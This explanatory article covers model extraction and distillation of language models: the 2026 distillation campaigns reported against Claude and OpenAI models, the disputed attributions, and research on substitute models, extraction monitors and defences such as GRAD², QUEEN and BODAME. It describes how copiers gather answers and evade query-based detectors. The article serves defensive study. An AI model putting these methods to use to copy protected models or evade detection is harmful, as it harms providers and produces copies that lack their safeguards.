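# Training a substitute model on the answers a suspected adversary has already received, and how much it leaks

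## What is model extraction, and why would a provider train on a suspect's past answers?

Model extraction is copying a machine-learning model that one can query but not see inside. The copier sends the model many queries, saves the answers, and trains a second model to answer in the same way. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers, but extraction needs only the answers that every customer receives.

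This kind of copying works because a language model learns from examples. In training, software shows the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Ordinary web pages can be used for this, but answers from a strong model teach many skills better. The first developer needed a great deal of computing and expert labour to build a model that can solve a hard programming problem, while the copier gets a worked solution for the price of one query. The copier starts with a model that already reads and writes well, often one that anyone can download, so the collected answers only have to teach it what it lacks.

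Engineers call it distillation when one model, the student, is trained on the answers of another, the teacher. Much of it is routine, since developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reserves the term "authorised distillation" in its *Issue Brief* (2026) for work inside one company or under a permissive licence, where the people training the student may also have access to the teacher's internal activity. Adversarial distillation often relies on the teacher's outputs alone, and often breaks the developer's terms of use.

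Companies define unauthorised distillation slightly differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised campaigns on an industrial scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train another. A start-up that openly trained on a few thousand answers, against the terms of use, would arguably meet only OpenAI's definition.

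The provider is the organisation that runs the protected model, uses it to answer queries, and wants to keep others from copying its capability. A pair is one query and its response. A suspected adversary is a user, or a group of linked accounts, that the provider believes is collecting answers to train a copy. The transcript is the set of all pairs the suspect has received so far. The copy is the model the adversary trains on what it has collected, and the substitute is a model the provider trains on the transcript for its own purposes.

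### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity. Accuracy is the fraction of test questions x for which the copy's answer C(x) equals the correct answer y(x). Fidelity is the fraction for which C(x) equals the protected model's answer M(x), whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose the protected model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. One copy also answers 90 correctly, but its ten mistakes fall on other questions, so it agrees with the original on only 80. A second copy gives the original's answer on 95 questions, including all ten of the original's mistakes, and gets the other five wrong. Its fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy is only 85%.

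Someone who wants a cheap rival product cares about accuracy and would rather not copy the original's mistakes. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to use the copy to study the original, for instance to search for inputs on which the original fails. Both are harder to measure for free text, because two essays or programs can differ in every line and still do the same job. Evaluators then have to run the programs, grade the essays, or judge whether two answers reach the same conclusion.

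### The two uses of a substitute

A single query rarely reveals extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any customer might write. Anthropic became suspicious of such prompts when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. A provider therefore tends to become suspicious only after it has sent out many answers, which it cannot take back. But if it keeps logs, it has the same prompts and answers as the suspect and can train on them too.

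One use of the substitute is to estimate past leakage, the capability that an adversary could already gain from the transcript. The provider trains a starting model on the transcript and tests it before and after. The adversary could have picked up any skill that the model gains from this training.

The number of pairs collected is a poor guide to capability, though counting them would be far easier than training a model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that what a student model can do also depends on the computing power available to train it. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can significantly improve coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it detected had gathered, though it gives no figures. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little on those subjects,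 because gains in general reasoning carry over. If that holds generally, a provider could read an entire transcript, find nothing alarming and still misjudge what has leaked, so it would have to train a model and test it. Besides the lost business, there is a safety risk, because the copy is unlikely to retain the safeguards that the provider built into the original.

The provider can also use the substitute as a replacement, sending it the suspect's queries instead of the protected model from the moment of suspicion. The suspect already has every query-answer pair in the transcript, so a model built only from those pairs should reveal little new. A substitute may reveal more, however, because it also retains whatever its starting model had learned.

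Banning a suspect would be simpler than serving it a substitute model, but a ban reveals that the provider has detected it. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each one it bans. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies advise providers to make targeted changes to their responses when they suspect malicious distillation. Using a substitute model would be a drastic change of this kind. The agencies also documented that the companies had tried to find out whether providers had altered a model's behaviour to frustrate them. The substitute's fidelity therefore matters to the provider too, because a suspect who notices the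 switch can move to other accounts, just as after a ban.

No published study appears to have carried out the whole process, from logging a suspect's queries and answers to deploying a substitute model trained on them. Anthropic's two accounts of its defences do not list such a substitute either. The evidence on whether it would work comes from experiments on separate parts of the process.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

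Anthropic published its first report on extraction campaigns against its Claude models on 23 February 2026. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each roughly a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three campaigns targeted coding, the use of software tools, and the reasoning needed to carry out long tasks independently, which are the skills that set Claude apart. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the laboratories used commercial proxy services that resell it.

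The MiniMax case comes closest to the situation in which a substitute model would be useful. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax had already received millions of answers, but Anthropic could not yet test the model trained on them. A substitute could have given an early estimate of what that model might do.

By 10 September, when it published its threat report, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China. It gave totals for five. The daily averages in the table are those totals divided by the number of days, counting May to July as 92 full days.

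| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

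The totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February count. They are a poor basis for ranking the companies because DeepSeek's figure covers only two weeks, during which its traffic ran at more than three times Moonshot's average. Not every exchange produced new training material for a student model. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and both Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude to grade answers. A provider building a transcript from such logs would first have to identify which exchanges a copier would train on.

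Some of the queries came from the laboratories' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. If Anthropic had switched those accounts to a substitute model, Moonshot's customers would have received the substitute's answers while believing that they were using Kimi.

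OpenAI's account of 30 September describes a smaller campaign and measures it in different units. The campaign sought to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of working through a task. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI counted up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that further investigation found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI had shut the campaign down by 28 July. The company said the attempts were not necessarily successful, but it did not publish a success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Google has reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their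 AI models*.

### Disputes over attribution

The companies made these attributions themselves. In February, Anthropic claimed high confidence in its own, citing matching IP addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic said the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. That is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the match.

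OpenAI more cautiously linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, and left open whether all the operators belonged to one group. It did not disclose how many of the 15,000 users it connected to Moonshot, so that figure does not show the extent of the company's involvement. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

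Moonshot had already denied in July that its model Kimi K3 was a product of distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also found evidence lacking for the American accusations against K3. The timing of the July campaign that OpenAI recorded gives the denial some support. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the heavy traffic began, so only the campaign's low-volume activity from the start of July could have shaped the model as first released. The denial does not settle the wider charge, because Anthropic's February account covers earlier traffic and its September count starts in May.

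In their advisory, the American agencies named StepFun and five companies that also appear in Anthropic's September report. They judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. eSecurity Planet reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a widely used and neutral technique. Later allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained new models on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rest largely on anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautions that similar outputs alone do not establish that one company trained on another's responses.

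Even a provider that identifies the right laboratory may assemble the wrong transcript. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. SenseTime, another of the seven laboratories, trained partly on exchanges bought from data vendors, which would appear in the provider's logs under other people's names. The gauge reads too low if the transcript misses purchased pairs, and too high if it includes other users' pairs. Including other users' pairs harms the replacement more than the gauge, because the substitute would then have learned from answers the suspect never received and could pass their content on.

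## How is a substitute trained on a transcript?

A provider trains a substitute much as an adversary trains a copy, because both work from the same queries and answers. Researchers use the word "surrogate" for both models. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists "surrogate model", "knockoff model" and "clone model" as other names for the adversary's copy. Several papers on defences use "surrogate" for a model that the provider trains.

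### Assembling the transcript

The provider first has to find all of the suspect's prompt-answer pairs in its logs. Moonshot used hundreds of varied accounts to hide its coordination, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*. Besides using technical traces in the requests, Anthropic confirmed one attribution by comparing the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product roadmap.

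Some software sends each request with the next access key in a list, so that no single key shows much traffic. This alone is weak evidence of extraction. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites public discussions in which users of ordinary coding tools ask for this feature, in one case to avoid hitting request limits. The text of the queries is also unreliable evidence. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested detectors that use only the queries. Two detectors caught an extraction method that writes its own queries from templates and follow-up questions, but when the copier drew its questions from a fixed pool of public data, the detectors could hardly tell them from normal use.

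After joining the accounts, the provider removes duplicate exchanges. A log may hold the same exchange twice because a connection failed and the customer's software tried again, and keeping both copies would give that answer too much weight. The provider should keep different answers to the same query, because the suspect received them all and together they show how much the protected model's answers vary.

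Each pair also needs a record of the model version that produced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so a transcript of that campaign would contain answers from at least two models. An estimate of past leakage should include the answers from every version, since the adversary can train on all of them. The provider should also log the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and any standing instructions sent with the query. Without those instructions in its training data, the substitute may learn to be terse, for example, only because the suspect had asked for short answers.

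The provider usually knows more about each answer than the suspect does. A classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed classes, computes a probability for every class, but the provider may send out only the largest few. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) reported that the language-model services of OpenAI and AI21 returned only 2% and 0.03% of the available probability information. The provider of a reasoning model may likewise withhold the model's reasoning from the customer. Training the substitute on the provider's full record would do the same harm as including other users' pairs, because the substitute would learn from material the suspect never received.

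Finally, the provider sets some pairs aside before training and uses them only for testing. Liu and colleagues kept all their test prompts separate from their extraction queries, and used different test sets for capability and fidelity. With real traffic, the provider needs to put each conversation, and each family of similar prompts, entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If a suspect has sent thousands of variations of one prompt, a random split puts near-copies of the training queries into the test set, and a substitute that has merely memorised its answers will look capable.

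### Choosing a starting model

The provider does not know which model the adversary will start from, so it can estimate leakage by trying several strong models that anyone can download. When it trains a replacement, it can start from any model it likes, though the choice also affects secrecy.

In their extraction experiments, Liu and colleagues used the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the protected model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model. 70B and 8B are the models' sizes in billions of weights. For most of their experiments on defences, they used a similar pair from the Qwen family. Both pairs are convenient for research but differ somewhat from the reported campaigns, since an adversary who copies Claude cannot start with a smaller Claude. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can also answer many test questions before it is trained on any extracted answers. Its score after training therefore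 partly reflects abilities it already had, so the provider also has to test the starting model.

For some purposes, the substitute may not need to match the adversary's model exactly. Mazeika and colleagues designed altered answers using one type of image network and tested them on adversaries who trained another type, VGG-16. The alterations worked almost as well as when the types matched. This is encouraging for a provider that wants to spoil a copy, but it doesn't show whether two language models would gain the same capability from the same transcript.

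### What training minimises

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the ones in the data. For a classifier that returns probabilities, the usual loss on one pair is the cross-entropy:

H(y, f(x)) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log f(x)ᵢ

Here x is the query, for example an image. The vector y holds the probabilities that the suspect received, with yᵢ the probability of class i. The substitute's probability for that class is f(x)ᵢ, and the sum Σᵢ runs over all classes. Suppose the protected model returned (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, while the substitute gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.89. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the substitute gave exactly the returned probabilities. The minimum is above zero because the protected model spread its probability over several classes.

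A language model's response consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a query q and a response with tokens r₁ to r_T, the loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁; θ)

The symbol θ stands for all the substitute's weights, T is the number of tokens in the response, and t runs from 1 to T. The expression p(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability the substitute gives token rₜ after reading the query and the earlier tokens of the response. If a response has three tokens and the substitute gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, it gives the whole response a probability of 0.1, and the loss is about 2.30. The provider adds up this loss over all pairs in its training set. The loss leaves out the query's tokens because the substitute has to learn to answer the suspect's queries, not to write them.

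A text answer carries less information per token than a vector of probabilities, because it shows only which token the protected model produced and not how likely the alternatives were. The provider could make up for this by training the substitute on the protected model's internal activity, but the substitute would again learn things that are not in the transcript. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a form of distillation like this, in which the student learns to match the teacher at every layer and not only in its final output.

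Liu and colleagues compared SeqKD, which trains on the plain answers, with five other extraction methods, allowing each up to 1,000 queries. The accuracy in the table is an average over six tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. The fidelity score, BERTScore, measures how similar two texts are in meaning and wording, with unrelated texts scoring about zero.

| Method | What the small model trains on | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
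|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The larger model's answers as they are | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Pairs of answers, one from each model, with the larger model's marked as better | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Only the final answer, without the surrounding text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Answers to queries that the method itself expands with follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeated comparisons between the larger model's answers and its own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
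| GAD | The answers, plus feedback from a network that learns to tell the two models apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

The plain method did as well on average as any of the elaborate ones, so a provider has good reason to start with it. But GAD, which came last on average, came first on school mathematics, with 86.05% against SeqKD's 84.84%. A provider worried about one skill should therefore try more than one method before concluding that the skill has not leaked.

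Model Leeching shows that capability and fidelity can differ widely. The small model solved about as many problems as under SeqKD, but it had never seen the larger model's full responses and did not write like it. Such a substitute is good enough for estimating capability, but a suspect would probably notice a replacement whose style had changed so much.

### Old answers and new queries

A table of saved answers would reproduce every old answer exactly but could not answer a new query. The adversary already has such a table, so an estimate of past leakage has to measure how well the substitute generalises to queries outside the transcript. A substitute used as a replacement has to generalise and also match the old answers, because the suspect can repeat an old query at any time.

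A model with four weights shows how a substitute can succeed at one task and fail at the other. Suppose the protected model multiplies each of four input numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results, so that y = w·x, with w = (3, −1, 2, 4). The suspect has sent only the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) and has received the answers 3 and −1.

Weights of the form (3, −1, a, b) fit both answers for any a and b. A common choice is the fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights, which is (3, −1, 0, 0). Ordinary training gives the same weights if they all start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and the third and fourth inputs were zero in both queries, so the third and fourth weights keep their starting values.

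This substitute answers the old queries exactly, but on a new query its error is 2x₃ + 4x₄. If the four inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. A model that always answered zero would have a mean squared error of 30, so training on the two answers helped, but the remaining error comes from x₃ and x₄, which the suspect never used.

In this example, the suspect could send (1, 0, 0, 0) another thousand times, which would make the transcript much longer without improving the substitute's fit. Held-out pairs can also mislead. If the provider had set aside the query (2, 5, 0, 0) for testing, the substitute would have given the correct answer, 1, and appeared perfect. Pairs from the suspect's traffic test only the kinds of query the suspect tends to send, so the provider also needs test queries from elsewhere.

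Training a language model on programming answers changes weights that the model also uses for other work, and may make it better or worse at that work. So nobody can tell from the weights what such a substitute has failed to learn, although this is possible with a model that has only four weights.

### When to stop

Training usually makes several passes through the data, called epochs. The substitute fits the old answers more closely with each epoch, but at some point its loss on the held-out pairs may start to rise, which suggests that it is memorising details of individual answers. A provider that wants good answers to new queries can save the model after each epoch and keep the version with the lowest held-out loss. A provider that wants close agreement on the old answers may want to train for longer. It makes sense to test several saved versions when estimating leakage, since the adversary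 can pick whichever works best.

Training on more answers does not always produce a better substitute. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison for four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. SeqKD's accuracy barely changed over this range, but its fidelity fell sharply at 10,000 and its text became more repetitive. Model Leeching lost accuracy, most steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. These results come from one pair of models and may not hold for others, but a provider that tests only a substitute trained on the entire transcript could underestimate what an adversary would get by training on a well-chosen part of it.

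### GRAD²: a surrogate that helps to alter answers

The closest published precedent for training on a suspect's queries is GRAD², a defence that Mazeika and colleagues developed for image classifiers. The provider trains a surrogate for 10 epochs to predict the protected model's probabilities on the adversary's queries, then uses the surrogate to work out how to alter the answers before sending them.

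The method relies on predicting how an answer will change a copy's weights. If y is the returned vector of probabilities, one training step moves the copy in the direction yᵀG, where the matrix G holds the effect of each weight on the log probability of each class. The provider cannot see the copy, so it computes G from the surrogate. It then looks for an altered vector ỹ that pushes the weights as far as possible in an unhelpful direction z. The entries of ỹ must still be valid probabilities, and their total change from y must not exceed a limit ε. The best solution is to move up to ε/2 of the probability to the class that pushes the weights furthest towards z, and take it from the classes that push them least. Mazeika and colleagues used the same z for every query, so that the small pushes add up over the training run.

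In one test, the adversary tried to copy a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, by sending 183,763 related images as queries. Without a defence, the copy misclassified 9% of the test images. GRAD² raised the copy's error rate to 16.4% while reducing the accuracy of the provider's own answers by one percentage point. The best earlier defence raised it to 12.6% with the same loss of accuracy. On a set of bird photographs, however, a rival method raised the copy's error rate more than GRAD² did at some settings.

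Earlier researchers had found that surrogates with random weights worked better than trained ones. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that the training data was the reason, because those researchers may have used the provider's own data. When Mazeika's team trained surrogates on the adversary's queries instead, they clearly outperformed the random ones. This is direct evidence that a suspect's queries help a provider imitate the model the suspect is building, at least for image classifiers.

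The choice of 10 epochs applies less well to a transcript. The adversaries in these tests trained for 50 epochs, and a surrogate stopped early resembled their copies at an early stage of training, when misleading answers seemed to do the most harm. Stopping after 20 to 40 epochs gave similar but usually slightly weaker results. These results don't show when a substitute would be most capable, or most faithful to the old answers. Mazeika and colleagues also assumed that the adversary sends all its queries in one batch, so the provider could train the surrogate before releasing any answers, whereas a provider with a transcript has already sent the accurate answers.

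### QUEEN: an estimate from the queries alone

In *QUEEN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues estimate, without training anything on the answers, what substitute a user's queries would support. An earlier paper, *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), describes a monitor that keeps and reports a running estimate of how much users could recover from the queries answered so far.

QUEEN, again for image classifiers, represents each image as a point on a plane, with the images of each class in a cluster. Queries near the centre of a cluster count as more sensitive, because Chen and colleagues found that central examples train a better classifier than peripheral ones. Let z be the query's point, c the centre of its class, and d the average distance of the class's training images from the centre. The sensitivity of the query is

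s = ½ erfc((‖z − c‖ − d) / d)

where ‖z − c‖ is the distance between the two points and erfc is the complementary error function, a standard function that falls smoothly from 2 to 0. At the centre s is about 0.92, and at distance d it is 0.5. Queries further out do not count towards the total, and neither do queries that lie within a small radius r of an earlier one, so near-duplicates add nothing. The total for a class is (r²/d²) Σ s², roughly the fraction of the cluster that the user has covered.

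When the total for a class passes a threshold, the provider starts to send falsified probabilities for sensitive queries. It chooses them by estimating the copy's current answers with a group of "shadow models". QUEEN resembles GRAD² in this respect, but the provider trains its shadow models on separate parts of its own training data. They don't reflect the answers the suspect has received, so they would not be suitable as a measure of leakage or as a replacement.

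Chen and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 queries. An undefended copy reached 87.42% accuracy. Under QUEEN, a copy trained directly on the falsified probabilities scored 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. But an adversary who kept only the most likely class from each answer still reached 81.17%, and one who used a statistical method to undo the changes reached 84.24%. The accuracy of the provider's own answers fell from 92.74% to 90.01%. A language model that returns only text gives an adversary no probabilities, so this kind of falsification is of little use there. The coverage estimate does not depend on falsification, but it assumes a fixed list of classes, which a request for an essay or a program does not have.

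### BODAME: a surrogate that answers the users

In the defence that Mori, Nitanda and Takeda (2021), in *BODAME*, propose, users receive the surrogate's answers and never those of the protected model. The provider wants a surrogate g that is close to the protected model f for ordinary customers, while a copy h that learns from g turns out badly. In symbols, it chooses g to

maximise E[ℓ(f(X), h(X))] while keeping E[ℓ(f(X), g(X))] ≤ ε

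The loss ℓ measures the difference between two answers, E is the average over ordinary customers' queries X, and ε is the drop in quality that the provider will accept. The adversary trains the copy h on g's answers to its own queries, so h depends on g. This makes the provider's problem bilevel, because the provider must solve the adversary's training problem to evaluate each candidate for g.

To solve it, the provider needs to know the adversary's queries, type of model and loss function, and in the more general version also the starting weights and the order of the training steps. A real provider has the queries but would have to guess the rest. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are stronger than in earlier work and present the results partly as a study of the most that a defence can achieve.

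In one experiment, the models predicted the quality of white wine from 11 measurements. The surrogate's mean squared error was 1.477, against 1.377 for the protected model. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, the ordinary queries were images of 0, 1 and 2, and the adversary's were images of 7, 8 and 9. The surrogate classified 98.47% of test images correctly, and the protected model 99.05%. A copy trained on the surrogate's answers was about 20 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the protected model's. The surrogate worked about equally well on fresh adversary queries of the same kind, so the provider did not have to retrain it.

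This was possible because of the gap between the two groups of queries. Mori and colleagues prove that if the adversary's queries cover the same range as the customers', and the copy can take the same form as the surrogate, the copy's average difference from the protected model cannot exceed ε. The surrogate then gives no protection beyond the quality that the provider has given up. If the ranges do not overlap, the provider can in some cases make the difference as large as it likes. The campaigns of 2026 look more like the overlapping case, which is worse for the provider, since they targeted coding and tool use, which ordinary customers also pay for.

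BODAME's surrogate also differs from a substitute trained on a transcript in its starting point. In the digit experiment, Mori and colleagues started with the protected model's weights and retrained only the final layers, so the surrogate contained most of the protected model. Its safety depended on giving wrong answers to the kinds of inputs the adversary was querying. A substitute trained only on past answers would have to answer those inputs correctly, and its safety would come from what it had never learned. The work on BODAME and the other two defences does not test such a substitute.

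## How much has already leaked?

A substitute's score on questions from outside the transcript shows what an adversary could have achieved with the same answers, similar skill and a similar starting model. The adversary may have trained its copy badly or never trained one, so the score doesn't show what it actually has.

The provider can read the result in two ways. Agreement is the substitute's fidelity to the protected model. Gap recovered is the part of the difference in test scores that training has closed:

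gap recovered = (substitute − start) / (protected − start)

Suppose the starting model scores 40, the protected model 80 and the substitute 58. Training has closed 18 points of the 40-point gap between the starting and protected models, so the gap recovered is 18/40 = 45%. Dividing 58 by 80, which gives 73%, would overstate the leak because the starting model already reaches 50% by that measure before training. The gap recovered is negative if training made the model worse.

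The formula becomes unreliable when the gap between the starting model's score and the protected model's score is small. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 58% is about 2 points, or about 5% of a 40-point gap. If the starting model had scored 74, the gap would be 6 points, and the same error would be more than a third of the gap. The provider therefore needs tests on which the protected model does much better than the starting model.

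It also needs to report each skill separately. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that a copier can spend its whole budget on one skill, which typically takes far less data to copy than a model's general ability. If a copier recovered 90% of the gap on one of ten tests and nothing on the others, the average would be 9%, which looks harmless.

### The first extraction monitor

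When Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues wrote *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, they knew of no earlier work that estimated how far an extraction had progressed. MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service, in which customers pay for each prediction from a model that runs on a cloud company's servers. The team monitored decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether an income exceeds a certain amount, until the input reaches a leaf, which gives its class, for instance "approve" or "refuse".

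For each user, the monitor trains a decision tree of its own on that user's queries and answers. It then measures how well this tree separates the classes in a validation set S, a collection of examples with known classes that the model's owner supplies. The measure starts from entropy:

Entropy(S) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of examples in class i. Entropy is zero if all examples belong to one class and highest if the classes are equally common. A tree T sends each example to one of its leaves, and S_l is the set of examples that reach leaf l. The information gain of the tree is the resulting drop in entropy:

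IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σ_l (|S_l| / |S|) Entropy(S_l)

The user's extraction status is 100 × IG(S, T_u) / IG(S, T_O), where T_u is the tree trained on the user's pairs and T_O is the owner's tree. The monitor sends a warning if the status passes a threshold chosen by the owner.

Suppose a validation set contains 100 loan applications, half of which should be approved. Its entropy is 1 bit. The owner's tree separates the two classes perfectly, so its information gain is also 1 bit. The user's tree has two leaves, one with 40 approvals and 10 refusals and the other with 10 approvals and 40 refusals. Each leaf has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so the information gain is 0.28 bits and the extraction status is 28%. The user's tree agrees with the owner's on 80 of the 100 applications. If the starting model is a coin toss, the gap recovered is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60%. The same copy scores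 28%, 60% or 80% depending on the measure, so a threshold chosen for one measure can't be used for another.

The estimate also depends on the validation set. If nearly all its examples belong to a few classes, it is a poor test of how well a model separates the classes. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore score the set before using it, by training a decision tree on it and measuring that tree's information gain on the owner's confidential training data.

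Keeping every query and retraining the trees takes more and more storage and computation, so a second monitor trains nothing. For each leaf of the owner's tree, it stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature among the user's queries that reached the leaf. These limits form a box. Suppose a leaf covers ages from 20 to 60 and incomes from 0 to 100,000, and the user's queries there span ages 30 to 50 and incomes 20,000 to 70,000. The box covers half of each range, so a quarter of the leaf. For each class, the monitor adds up the volumes of the boxes and divides by the total volume of the class's leaves. It then averages these fractions, weighting each class by how common it is.

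This works because, when the features are numerical, the inputs that reach a leaf form a box. If two queries reach the same leaf, every input between them does too. The user knows when two queries share a leaf because BigML, the platform in the experiments, returned the leaf's identifier with each answer. Two prompts to a language model give no such guarantee about the prompts "between" them. QUEEN's coverage estimate for images relies on a looser version of the same idea.

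Both methods can pool the pairs of several users who may be working together. Checking every possible group soon becomes impractical as the number of users grows, so the monitor starts with the user who has learned most and repeatedly adds the one whose pairs raise the status most. To find a group of five among ten users, it trains 40 trees instead of 252. Finding a group of five among the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would take about 120,000 training runs, which is feasible with small trees but not with language models. The search finds the group that would know most if its members were colluding, but it doesn't show whether they are.

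Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitors on four models, including ones that predicted a taxpayer's state and whether Gmail would mark an email as important. Some attackers sent random queries, while others used a path-finding algorithm that works out the tree's rules leaf by leaf. In one test, ten users ran the path-finding attack at the same time. After 1,000 queries from each, the coverage method gave an extraction status of 28% for a single user, 51% for three users together and 69% for five. Five users together had extracted only about two and a half times as much as one, presumably because much of what they learned overlapped.

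The researchers also compared the estimates with the agreement that the attackers' own models reached, and the coverage method came closer. Early in a path-finding attack, the information-gain estimate was higher than the attacker's agreement, because the monitor's tree learned from everything in the pairs while the attacker used them only to recover one rule after another. The monitor's estimate of the leak was arguably correct, since the attacker could have trained a tree on the same pairs. Kesarwani and colleagues called their estimates approximate and proposed, as future work, using "proxy" models to extend the monitor to neural networks and other model types. A substitute trained on a transcript would be such a proxy.

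### Adjusting noise to the estimated leak

In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) used a running estimate of leakage to decide how much to alter the next answer. Differential privacy adds random noise to answers to limit what they reveal. The noise increases as a parameter ε, called the privacy budget, gets smaller. Yan and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat noise of constant strength by repeating each query many times and averaging the answers.

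Their monitor trains no substitute. It compares each new pair u with the protected model's training data D and with the matrix Q of all earlier pairs:

I_u = PCC(D, u) · I_D − PCC(Q, u) · I_Q

PCC is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. I_D and I_Q are the entropies of the training data and of the earlier pairs. The first term estimates how much of the training data's information the new pair carries, and the second subtracts what the attacker already had. The monitor adds up these amounts for each class and divides the total by the information in that class to get an extraction status.

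The budget for answer i is then

εᵢ = √(p (L_t − Lᵢ))

where Lᵢ is the leak so far, L_t is the most that the owner will tolerate, and p is a constant that makes the total budget run out at L_t. In the paper's example, L_t is 10 and p works out at 0.1. The budget starts at 1, falls to 0.5 when the leak reaches 7.5, and then drops quickly to zero. The early answers, which ordinary customers also receive, stay fairly accurate.

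Yan and colleagues compared their monitor with the decision-tree monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues on a spam filter. The attacker repeated its set of queries 17 times in one case and 36 times in the other.

| Repetitions | Copy's agreement with the filter | Yan's monitor | Kesarwani's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 69.90% | 60.74% | 29.47% |
| 36 | 89.94% | 82.38% | 60.04% |

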